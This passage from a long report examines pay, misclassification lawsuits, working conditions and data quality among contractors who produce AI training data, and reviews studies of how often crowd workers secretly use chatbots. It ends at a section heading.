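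One possible explanation is that many of the 30,000 were not working. Contractors may stay registered with Mercor between projects, and Fortune used the same number for everyone the company had hired in the previous year. If only one in ten worked on a given day, they would have averaged a little over five hours each, something like a regular job, while most contractors waited for work.

The other possibility is that $95 is not the average pay per hour worked. At that rate, $1.5 million a day pays for about 110,000 hours a week across the whole company. If the 5,000 people on Musen had each worked 20 hours a week, they would have accounted for 100,000 of those hours. Mercor would then have had to pay everyone else an average of about $800 an hour to reach its daily total, which isn't believable. If they had each worked ten hours a week, everyone else would have averaged about $156 an hour,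 which is possible but still high.

Nobody outside Mercor knows how many hours Musen's contractors worked, and 5,000 was the project's peak. But a simple explanation would be that Mercor averaged its rates across projects or job offers, without accounting for the hours worked at each rate. A few projects for doctors would then raise the average as much as a few projects the size of Musen would lower it.

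If the true average were closer to $31 an hour, the national figure on Mercor's website, $50 a day would pay for about 11 hours a week. This would fit better with Fortune's report that some contractors work ten hours a week and others 40 or more. It would also mean that Mercor paid about the same as its rivals Scale AI and Surge AI, which Foody said paid about $30 an hour.

On either reading, Mercor's average contractor received about $350 a week before tax, but pay varied enormously. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much from one hour on a data project as another contractor did in a week.

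### Lawsuits over contractor status

Vendors can offer such small and irregular amounts of work because they treat workers as independent contractors. California employers must pay employees at least the minimum wage, pay extra for overtime, provide breaks and reimburse work expenses. Independent contractors have none of these rights. Workers have sued Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, arguing that the companies misclassified them.

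California uses what lawyers call the ABC test. The law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove all of the following:

- A: the worker is free from the company's control and direction
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business
- C: the worker has an independent business or trade of the same kind

The second condition is especially hard for a data vendor to meet, because producing training data is its usual business. The third may become harder to meet as paid writing work shrinks. A laid-off reporter whose only income comes from one vendor does not have the independent business that a freelance editor with several clients plausibly has.

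Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI contractor, brought the first of these cases in San Francisco in December 2024. His complaint alleged that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce pay, as New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reported. According to King & Siegel, he also alleged that software took periodic screenshots of contractors' computers, that Scale moved people to lower-paying projects without notice, and that it docked their pay when a task took longer than Scale had estimated. If a contractor at $30 an hour spent 90 minutes on a task Scale had estimated at 60, and was paid for only 60, the real rate would be $20 an hour.

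Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million. The settlement, which has preliminary court approval, covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. It leaves the legal question undecided, so other vendors can still argue that their contractors are independent. King & Siegel sees the payment as a sign that Scale would have struggled to pass the test, though the firm also uses its article to seek clients with similar claims.

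Disputes over unpaid time could continue even if workers were classified as employees. Gazetteer SF described a later suit against Scale by a woman who said she was a full-time employee. She alleged that the company's tracking software did not count meetings and phone calls, that she received no breaks, and that Scale discouraged her from recording overtime. By then, the US Department of Labor had dropped an investigation of the company.

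The law firm behind McKinney's suit brought a similar class action against Surge AI in California in 2025. According to Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, the suit mainly alleges that Surge tightly controlled how and when its contractors worked, and that it did not pay them for the extensive training and testing required before a project. The allegation about control is relevant to condition A. Unpaid training and testing would lower contractors' effective hourly pay even if Surge paid every advertised rate in full.

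The largest case by number of workers is *White v. Mercor*, filed in a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026. In *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, Koo (2026) reported the allegation that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. California's test is state law, so it does not automatically apply to this case.

*AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that Mercor first responded in June by asking the judge to send the case to arbitration. A private arbitrator would then decide it instead of a court. Mercor's agreement with its workers requires arbitration, according to ClaimsHero, a company gathering contractors' claims over a data breach. If the judge grants the request, the public may never see the payment records that a trial would reveal.

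Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* describes the work as freelance and project-based, much as the company's spokesperson did when Musen ended. Short projects would not settle workers' employment status in California, because none of the three conditions concerns how long a job lasts.

These cases could change what human training data costs. California's minimum wage was $16.50 an hour in 2025, so Nova's $16 would have been illegal for any worker there whom a court considered an employee. Vendors might respond by paying more, by hiring fewer people for more hours each, or by moving general work to other states and countries. Specialists already earn far more than the minimum, so treating them as employees would mainly add the cost of taxes and benefits.

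### Prices and scarcity

Low and falling rates usually mean that buyers can easily find all the workers they want. Nova is good evidence that general labelling skill is plentiful, because Mercor still wanted thousands of people for the work but expected enough of them to accept 24% less. The dismissals at xAI are weaker evidence of a glut, because xAI had decided it needed less general work.

For writing, the evidence suggests a plentiful supply of workers but not a steep fall in pay. In 2024, Scale AI's platform Outlier advertised technical writing at up to $30 an hour, the same maximum that Mindrift now offers English writers. The comparison is rough because the vendors are different and the jobs differ slightly, but after two years of inflation the same maximum is worth less. Demand for training data grew quickly over that period, and vendors would probably have had to raise their rates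 if they had been short of competent writers. The loss of other paid writing helps explain why they did not, since a copywriter with fewer clients may accept $30 an hour for time that would otherwise be unpaid.

High rates for specialists partly reflect what these people can earn elsewhere, so they are only limited evidence of a shortage. A vendor that wants to hire a civil rights attorney has to compete with clients who already pay hundreds of dollars an hour, and this would be true even if there were plenty of such attorneys. Rising rates or jobs that stayed vacant for months would be stronger evidence of a shortage than a single high price.

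The poetry rate is more revealing because few poets have other clients who pay $150 an hour, so Mercor is unlikely to be matching their outside income. It evidently believes that a few poets can do something that a writer paid $30 an hour cannot. However, the rate comes from a secondary source, and it is hard to tell whether this is a real market or a few jobs that attract publicity without knowing how many poets Mercor hires.

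Low pay for writing also doesn't mean that excellent editors are common. An editor's judgement is harder to check than a law licence or a doctorate, and a short online test may not separate a very good editor from an adequate one. A vendor that can't tell them apart has to offer both the same rate. If that rate is $30 an hour, the best editors will tend to stay away if they still have better-paid work, and the vendor will hire other people and may not notice the difference.

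## What contractors report about the work

Data vendors have recruited people with the skills that developers want. A screenwriter with credits on several streaming series and a news photographer with more than a decade of experience are among those who have described the work to reporters. But many contractors describe short time limits, confusing instructions and sudden dismissals, which could prevent them from using those skills.

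### Who takes the work

The fullest account is Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next*, a feature that The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

One contractor, Chris, used to draft episodes of an unscripted television show. In late 2024 the production company told him it no longer needed him, and he later found out it was using ChatGPT to draft new episodes. The following October he accepted an offer to write an entire science fiction screenplay for a major AI company, and training AI became his only income. Lindsay, a graphic designer and illustrator in her fifties, lost 85% of her work in a year. She blames generative AI, though she has less direct evidence than Chris.

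Mimi, a screenwriter who has worked on several streaming shows, found Mercor through a link another screenwriter posted in a Writers Guild of America Facebook group. In *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay for Wired, Ruth Fowler (2026) compares the work to waiting tables, the traditional second job of people in film. Fowler completed 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months, an average of one about every twelve days.

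These people did not necessarily lose their earlier work to AI. Shoot days in Los Angeles fell by 48% between 2021 and 2025, according to a Guardian article quoted in Steve Brodner's *Slop Till You Drop* (2026). The Guardian blamed the pandemic, the strike and the end of the streaming boom.

Vendors also attract people who have not lost a profession. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists full-time employees who want extra income and recent graduates with advanced degrees alongside underemployed writers. In Europe, a research team posted a short survey as a task on several data platforms and received more than 5,000 responses. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that many respondents were highly educated, and that they often struggled to enter the ordinary labour market because they were migrants or cared for relatives. Some educated people would therefore remain in this workforce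 even if paid writing recovered.

### What journalists do as AI trainers

Vendors have deliberately recruited journalists. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) found dozens of job advertisements, including some from Scale AI, that named journalists as preferred candidates. A Scale AI spokesperson said that journalists make "great general contributors" because they write well and understand texts. Vendors also advertise writing work at generalist rates.

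| Journalist | Company | Main work | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla McCanna, US | Outlier | projects for writing experts | about $35 an hour | Nieman Lab |
| Eliza Partika, US | Outlier | scoring chatbot conversations | mostly $17 to $20 an hour | Nieman Lab |
| Darius Osborne, US | Meta | checking AI-generated videos | better than journalism | Reuters Institute |
| Khaleda Khan, Canada | xAI | correcting the chatbot Grok | better than journalism | Reuters Institute |
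| Bisma Farooq, India | Invisible Technologies | labelling images and text | usually worse than journalism | Reuters Institute |
| Bettina Blass, Germany | tisix.io | writing rules for a news-writing tool | usually worse than journalism | Reuters Institute |

Some of this work is close to ordinary editing. Partika reads anonymised conversations between chatbots and real users, usually in blocks of 30 minutes, and scores the answers against a rubric. If a user asked for a cover letter, she checks that the letter mentions the experience the job requires, has correct grammar and uses a tone that suits an application. If a user asked about Hamlet's soliloquy, she checks the interpretation against current scholarship.

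All the Outlier contractors who spoke to Nieman Lab said they spent much of their time checking facts. Many compared it to spot-checking an article, in which an editor verifies the names, figures and main claims. At xAI, Khan traced how Grok had reached an answer and corrected fabricated facts in its output about politics, crime and breaking news. Blass had to explain journalistic conventions that reporters take for granted, such as putting the most important facts first.

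Other journalists hardly used their training. Osborne looks for visual errors and inappropriate content in videos, and told the Reuters Institute he felt he was not using journalism skills at all. Farooq's tasks included anonymising images and flagging incorrect language. She stopped taking them because she found the competition for work exhausting and thought it was dulling her creativity. A vendor can truthfully tell a developer that journalists produced its data even if the task did not require a journalist.

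Several of the contractors liked the work, and not only for the money. Khan was surprised by how many of her skills were useful and how many writers she met at xAI. McCanna could work from anywhere, learned about tools she expected to encounter in later jobs, and recommended Outlier to her classmates. Cory Clark, a reporter and photographer in Philadelphia, recommended it to other journalists as a way to pay the rent.

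Training AI can also subsidise journalism. Osborne's salary from Meta lets him keep freelancing in his spare time. But Clark stopped seeking new freelance assignments when he joined Outlier, and had to find another part-time job when its projects ran out in summer 2024.

McCanna, Osborne and Khan were all recent graduates who could not find staff jobs in journalism. They turned to AI training when young reporters would normally start learning from newsroom editors. Three people can't show how common this is, but their experience differs from that of a veteran who sells skills built over many years.

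### Why the work starts and stops

Projects are irregular partly because of how developers buy data. In the usual cycle, as Dzieza describes it, a developer discovers that its model is weak in chemistry, for example, and pays a vendor to find chemists. Once they have produced enough data, the vendor pauses the project while the developer tests how the data affect the model. The developer may then request slightly different tasks. If these take longer, the price the vendor agreed to is too low, so it cuts contractors' pay or tells them to work faster. The developer may also end the project or choose another vendor.

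A senior employee at a large vendor told Dzieza that developers withhold information from vendors, and that vendors therefore do the same to contractors. Vendors recruit more people than they need because a contractor waiting for work costs them nothing.

Katya, the former freelance journalist whom a recruiter had promised copywriting work, enjoyed her first project at Mercor, which involved writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Mercor's next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening and required her to join a video call 45 minutes later. On that project, managers announced new tasks in a chat channel, and contractors dropped whatever they were doing to claim them.

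Other vendors distribute work similarly. The Pulitzer Center describes a Mindrift project called Elephant, for which workers had to post elephant emojis to show their interest. Those who responded too slowly did not get a place. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a contractor in Portugal who said that Outlier sometimes announced tasks at one in the morning, and that they were gone by the time the contractor woke up. These systems favour workers who are awake and respond quickly, who may not be the best people for the task.

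Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job rather than temporary projects. This is a fair description of the contracts, but it does not explain why pay averages only about $350 a week. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, so people who registered and then left are probably not the only reason the average is low.

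Unpaid training lowers earnings further. AlgorithmWatch's reporters interviewed more than 50 contractors who worked for Outlier and its competitors. One was John, a doctoral student in literature in Brighton, who earned $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training:

(36 × $15) / (36 + 12) = $11.25 an hour

One Outlier contractor earned less than the British minimum wage. He spent two of his unpaid hours preparing for a project that never started. Outlier responded to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

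These terms were once more familiar to poorer workers. Julián Posada of Yale University, who studied Venezuelan data workers, argues that the same terms are now spreading to doctors and lawyers (Hendrix, 2026, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*).

### A survey of 160 American data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, includes survey figures as well as interviews, which can explain how a problem arises but not how many people it affects. AWU-CWA is a union for people who work for Google's parent company, Alphabet, or for its suppliers. TechEquity campaigns for better economic conditions in the technology industry. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each.

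The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly for food or health care. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employers paid them for this time.

A worker with the median wage and hours who also spent three unpaid hours waiting would earn $13.59 for each hour at the computer. With eight unpaid hours, that would fall to $11.76. More than half of respondents said they were not paid for the tests they took to qualify for work.

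The respondents valued the remote work and flexible hours, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. About a third reported a disability. One rater for Google's products had left a job on a campus after catching Covid three times, and found online work safer.

The survey poorly represents the experts Mercor advertises. Most respondents were employees rather than contractors, and the largest groups worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Many rated search results or chatbot answers for Google. Contractors made up about a fifth of the sample and had a higher median wage of $20.50, but that figure is based on only 21 of them.

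AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questionnaire on union members, then distributed it through social media and networks of workers. People with a complaint were probably more likely to respond. The Alphabet Workers Union also had an interest in the results. Its press release for the report, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), called on data workers to join its campaign. Some figures are also carelessly reported; for example, the share of contractors is 19% in one place and 23% in another.

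Scale AI, whose interest was opposite to the union's, published its own survey, in which 94% of contractors had other professional or academic commitments. In the union's survey, 45% of workers had no other job. Both figures could be correct, since the surveys covered different people and used different questions, but neither describes the whole industry.

### Less time for each task

These conditions could damage training data, most clearly by leaving people too little time to do the work properly. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that requirements increased as a project continued, while the time allowed and the pay fell. Katya's third project was almost identical to her first, but she also had to find prompts that made the model fail, with the same amount of time for each task and for $8 an hour less.

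A retail expert on another Mercor project saw the target time for each task fall from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. A contractor who still needed eight hours but recorded only the target time would be paid for 44% of their time. Chris had seen colleagues admit to exceeding a target and disappear from the project the next day, so he began switching off the time-tracking software and finishing tasks without pay.

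If contractors don't record their extra hours, the time target will look realistic in the vendor's records, and the vendor may reduce it again. People who record their time honestly will look slow and may lose their places. Contractors who can't afford to work unpaid have to check less carefully or find a shortcut, such as asking a chatbot.

In the union's survey, 69% of workers had to meet a target time, and more than half of those workers said the time was often too short to complete the task accurately. One Telus worker had five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours.

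Vendors have a legitimate reason to set time targets, since people paid by the hour can otherwise take as long as they like. Some workers may also call a target too short when most of their colleagues can meet it. The survey measured how many workers felt rushed, but neither the union nor the journalists measured how many mistakes those workers made. To do that, a vendor would have to give similar workers the same tasks with different time limits and have independent experts check the results.

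### Instructions that override judgement

Only 14% of the surveyed workers said the standards they had to meet were completely clear, and 46% received tasks at least weekly for which they lacked adequate training. AWU-CWA and TechEquity emphasise that 87% regularly received such tasks, but that figure is less useful because it appears to include everyone who did not answer "never", and many of these people said it happened only about once a month.

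Contractors commonly complain about poor instructions. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that they caused 75% of bad or unusable work. Chris told Dzieza that when contractors at Mercor asked for guidance, a young manager might reply with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and tell them to use their judgement, and that they could lose their jobs if their judgement was wrong.

Sometimes raters are clearly instructed to rate answers outside their expertise. Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they were not qualified to judge. It then began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater might approve a medical answer because it was well written, without noticing that the recommended dose was dangerous.

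Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said managers told workers to ask Google's Gemini model when they did not know something, because independent research took too long. If Gemini was wrong, a rater who followed this instruction could approve the same mistake in another model's answer, and the developer would record that approval as a human judgement.

Reviewers can have a similar effect. A business expert at Outlier said a reviewer without business expertise had marked down their work. Managers often advised people in this position to raise their average score by completing more tasks instead of appealing. An expert who follows this advice has a good reason to write what the reviewer expects next time, even if it is wrong.

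However, developers need some conformity, because the reward model would learn from contradictory examples if every rater defined a good answer differently. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly because they agreed with its researchers. Conformity becomes harmful when the shared standard is wrong and the people who could correct it are afraid to disagree. Google's policy change is documented, while the other examples are workers' accounts. None of these sources measured how the instructions affected a trained model.

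### Sudden dismissals

On Data Annotation Tech, the platform through which Surge AI hires its contractors, people often discover they have lost their jobs when they log in and find no tasks. They call this the "dash of death". One man was teaching voice models to respond with appropriate feeling, such as using different tones for a user whose dog had died and one planning a trip. One morning his tasks had disappeared and the support button no longer worked, and he never learned why.

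Another former contractor describes a similar experience in *digital boss, part one* (2026), a post on the blog *of poets & processors*. After nearly a year on a waiting list and a couple of months of work, the contractor received a dismissal email in the middle of the night, with no explanation. The contractor suspects that an algorithm made the decision but has no direct proof.

In the union's survey, 31% of workers said that an employer or platform had suspended them, usually without pay. Outlier suspended one contractor for three months for supposedly breaking its rules, then reversed the decision after a manager intervened. The contractor concluded that software had made a mistake. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, said that platforms claim they don't give explanations because doing so would help scammers.

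That concern is reasonable, but honest workers then can't learn from their mistakes. A vendor also loses what an experienced rater has learned about a project, such as how to apply a vague criterion consistently. When Mercor replaced Musen with Nova, it removed the help channels and stopped contractors from messaging one another directly, so experienced contractors had fewer ways to help newcomers.

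Workers on several platforms independently describe sudden dismissals, so the evidence that vendors do this is fairly strong. The claim that these dismissals lower data quality is an inference. Some of the dismissed workers may have been careless or dishonest, in which case removing them would improve the data. To find out, an outsider would need the vendor's quality scores from before and after the dismissals.

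### Working for an unnamed client

Outlier hides its clients behind code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics. One of its language specialists told AlgorithmWatch that the company strictly forbids contractors from discussing who the client might be. Mercor contractors are so worried about breaking their confidentiality agreements that they invent further code names for projects when they talk online.

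Hiding a developer's identity can improve the data, because raters can't favour a company they like. But contractors often don't know what the data are for either. Ernest, a former online tutor, marks the exact moments when people start and stop speaking in short recordings. Nobody has told him why, but he assumes the work helps chatbots converse more naturally.

The best answer to a chatbot user can depend on what the user needs. On her second project, Katya rated chatbot conversations with users who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. A learner may need short sentences and common words, while a fluent speaker might find the same answer dull. If the instructions don't say which users the developer wants to help, two good editors could reasonably choose different answers, and the developer might then treat their disagreement as carelessness. This risk follows from how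 the work is organised, but no one has measured how often it occurs.

Confidentiality also makes it harder for contractors to prove how good they are and for another vendor to check their record. One Mercor agreement lets contractors say only that they provided expertise in a particular field to improve models for a leading AI company. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this confidentiality gives developers power over prices, because workers can't demand what they are worth without showing what they have done.

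## Studies of workers who secretly use AI models

A worker who is short of time can paste a task into a chatbot and submit the result as their own. Researchers have found signs of this in from 1% to more than 80% of the work they examined, depending mainly on the platform and the task. Nearly all of that work came from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on open platforms. No public study measures how often workers do this when producing the preference data that vendors sell to leading developers.

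### An early estimate from Mechanical Turk

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) is the source of the best-known early figure. Its title is an old nickname for Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people did work that seemed to come from a machine. Around 1 June 2023, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They chose this task because it is tedious for a person and easy for ChatGPT. After removing two duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers. The instructions did not mention AI, so workers who used it broke no rule.

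General-purpose detectors were not good enough. One of them, GPTZero, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. They therefore built a detector for this one task:

1. They collected text that people had certainly written: the 16 original abstracts, and 128 summaries from a version of the task that other workers had done before ChatGPT existed.
2. They gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and had it write 20 summaries of each abstract, 320 in all.
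3. They trained a small language model to tell the human text from ChatGPT's. It was right 99% of the time on summaries they had kept out of training, and 97% of the time on abstracts it had never seen.
4. They ran this classifier on the 46 new summaries. For each one, it gave a probability that ChatGPT had written it.

Twenty-one summaries (46% of the total) had a probability above 50%, and fifteen (33%) had a probability above 98%. The published range of 33 to 46% therefore reflects two cut-offs, not a margin of error. The margins of error are 20 to 45% for the strict cut-off and 31 to 61% for the loose one.

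The researchers also recorded every keystroke, which they used to check the classifier. Five summaries were typed without any pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This supports the classifier only weakly, because one that wrongly flagged 45% of typed summaries would still pass five in a row about one time in twenty. The other 41 summaries involved some pasting, often of phrases from the abstract, so the researchers measured how much of the abstract reappeared word for word in each summary. Thirteen of the pasted summaries had almost no overlap with the abstract, which suggests that the text came from somewhere else. The classifier flagged ten of these.

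A sample of 44 workers is large enough to show that model use was common on this task, since even the lowest plausible figure is a fifth, but too small to show whether the rate was nearer a quarter or a half. It is also weak evidence about other kinds of work, such as choosing the better of two answers, because the researchers deliberately picked a task that suited a chatbot.

### Asking workers to stop

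A month later, a larger team repeated the task on Prolific. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that 33% to 35% of 168 workers had used a model. The classifier's results were consistent with the copying records. It flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had copied text and 9% of the rest.

The team then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. Some workers got no instruction about AI, some got an indirect request to use their own words, and some got a direct request not to use a model. The researchers also showed some workers the abstract as an image, which prevented them from copying it, and disabled copying and pasting for others.

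| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut estimated AI use from about 28% to about 16%. The indirect request had no clear effect. With only about 80 workers in each version, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

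Afterwards the researchers asked the workers whether they had used ChatGPT. Among those given no instruction and no obstacle, 15.8% said they had. Among those directly asked not to use a model, but given no obstacle, only 3.0% did, although the classifier's estimate of use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The request seems to have reduced admissions more than it reduced use. Across the whole experiment, the evidence was especially strong against 31 workers, who had, for example, finished implausibly fast or pasted in fragments of ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them admitted using it.

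Preventing model use also lowered the quality of the summaries, measured by the share of the abstract's essential keywords that each one kept. Earlier research had found that this measure closely matched people's ratings. Summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40.1% of the keywords, while those it attributed to people kept 31.2%. Even among the apparently human summaries, directly asking workers not to use a model reduced keyword retention by 6.2%, possibly because some of them would otherwise have had a little help from a model that the classifier couldn't detect.

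The summaries attributed to a model were also more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the human ones. A vendor that grades each answer separately would miss this similarity and would therefore tend to prefer the chatbot's work, even though a developer who pays people for demonstrations is presumably paying partly for variety.

### Newer estimates

In a survey reported in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants from Prolific said they had used a model to help answer open-ended questions. That figure is a share of people, not of answers, and it includes those who asked a chatbot to tidy a sentence as well as those who submitted a whole answer from one. According to an account of the research published by Stanford's business school, about a quarter used models sometimes and fewer than a tenth used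 them very frequently. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts.

The share of workers flagged for using AI models can differ greatly between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from outside, anyone who pasted something into every open question, and anyone who admitted using a model. These rules flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

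The second figure may not represent 41 separate people. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were working together. None of the Prolific participants had closely related addresses. Xu and Malkin also could not independently confirm that the people they flagged had used a model.

In another version of the survey, the researchers disabled pasting for participants on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5% still used a model, and some seem to have switched off the code that recorded their typing. Disabling pasting stopped some people from using a chatbot but didn't get them to do the work, as 29.4% of participants now gave useless answers, such as replying "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

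The most informative study is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers persuaded 408 Prolific workers to share their ChatGPT histories and work records. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers looked up what each worker had asked ChatGPT while a paid task was open, and used a model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer.

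Sixty-eight percent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a task at least once, but it had contributed to only 1.0% of submissions. This share did not rise over the three years. Twenty-one people, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the affected submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.4%.

The 1% is compatible with the estimate of about 30% in 2023, because the earlier figure was for one laborious writing task, while the 1% is an average over everything people do on Prolific, including many questionnaires that take less effort to answer than to paste into a chatbot. The 1% could also be too low, because 76.5% of the workers used other AI services whose records Sehgal and colleagues did not have. People who cheat heavily may also be less willing to hand over their histories, although those who declined to share their work records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed.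 However, everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly, which should raise the figure.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 workers without selecting them for AI use. Asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help with a Prolific study. Others answered a list experiment, in which each person reports only how many statements on a list are true of them. Only some lists include the statement about using AI, so the difference between the average counts gives the share of workers who used it without revealing who they are. This method produced an estimate of 14%.

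Both figures look much too low. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a task, the same share as among the observed workers, they alone would make up 43% of everyone surveyed. The observed workers may have had more experience on the platform, and so more opportunities to use ChatGPT, and people may forget asking a chatbot for help once two years ago. Even so, a vendor is unlikely to learn much by asking its contractors whether they use AI.

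In 53% of the affected submissions, ChatGPT helped with a choice, a rating or another answer from a fixed set. Prolific's own detector checks only open-ended text, so it would miss these. Preference data has the same problem, because a rater choosing between two answers submits only a single letter, which has no writing style to examine.

Researchers approved 99.6% of the affected submissions for payment, almost exactly the same rate as for the rest. Workers were paid for all 60 of the affected submissions where the instructions explicitly prohibited AI.

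In all these studies, people took part themselves and asked a chatbot for help. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes this from full delegation, in which an AI agent completes the whole study with little or no human oversight. Full delegation still seems rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint in which researchers tested about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text a chatbot had probably written. At a thirteenth company, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. Prolific paid for the research and built the detector, so it has an interest in the result.

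### What researchers did with affected data

Crowd workers' answers also go into datasets that academics use to train and test models. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 believed they had seen model use.

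The 56 datasets were not necessarily clean. Among researchers with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience, 60% had seen the problem, which suggests that newer ones either missed it or had run fewer studies. People worried about the problem were also more likely to answer the survey. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

The 44 researchers could give more than one answer about what they did next:

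- 25 excluded the affected answers
- 12 kept them with a label
- 11 set them aside for separate analysis
- 6 kept them with no special treatment
- 17 rejected the workers' submissions, and 17 blocked workers
- 13 took no action against anyone

Some suspected model text therefore entered research data without a label, even when the researchers had noticed it. Their suspicions were also uncertain. Twenty-eight researchers relied on a writing style that resembled AI and 28 on unusually fast work, while only five used an automated detector. Speed may be a poor clue, because suspected model users in Xu and Malkin's survey were slower than everyone else. They took a median of about ten minutes compared with about six, though this difference could be chance.

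Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, usually a warning or an attention check. Five of the ten who expected it but took no precautions said they had not known what to do.

### Vendors' bans and monitoring

Data vendors have more at stake than academics because their customers are paying for work by qualified people. According to Josh Dzieza's feature in The Verge, the vendors all strictly forbid contractors to use AI, and their employees describe a constant battle to screen it out. Mercor requires contractors to install monitoring software. One program, Insightful, tracked to the second what Chris, a former television writer, did on his computer. If he stopped typing for a few minutes, it prompted him to say whether he was working.

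This didn't stop the retail expert whose target time had more than halved. Her job was to write prompts that would make a model fail. She switched Insightful off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to word a prompt they couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human. The vendor's records would have shown a contractor meeting her target with a natural-sounding prompt.

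The harm this does depends on the task. If her prompt made the developer's model fail, it was still useful, though perhaps less like a question a shop manager would ask. A rater who copies a chatbot's preference, however, gives the developer no human judgment.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) describes how projects for OpenAI, some with more than ten thousand contractors, check for AI use. Some contractors review others' work, and an internal document tells them to judge the overall pattern of the work. They may not use GPTZero or any other detector, because these tools are unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, including the writing assistant Grammarly, or tell contractors why they suspect them, since that would help people hide their AI use.

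The reviewers look for repetitive words, very fast work, and punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many dashes. A practised copywriter might show at least two of these signs without using a chatbot. Because the reviewers keep their reasons secret, a wrongly suspected writer would find it hard to object.

One contractor told Cox that managers dismiss people for using AI "all the time". Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a dismissal letter citing the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts prohibit contractors from using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

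This is good evidence that hidden model use happens on projects for a leading developer and that vendors punish it. It doesn't show how common this is, because nobody knows how many contractors the reviewers miss. Vendors may know more from their own audits, but they haven't published the results.

Figures from crowd work are a poor guide to how often vendors' contractors secretly use AI models. Contractors have more to lose than survey respondents, and many work under monitoring software, so they may cheat less. But they also do long, difficult writing tasks under time pressure, and Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT use was more likely on longer and better-paid tasks. The 1% average on Prolific could therefore be much too low for contractors writing rubrics, and the 84% on Mechanical Turk is almost certainly too high.

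Catching workers who break the rules also wouldn't remove answers from those whose managers had told them to ask a model, as at GlobalLogic. This differs from openly agreed use of AI, where the developer knows that workers are using it.

### Why detectors accuse honest workers

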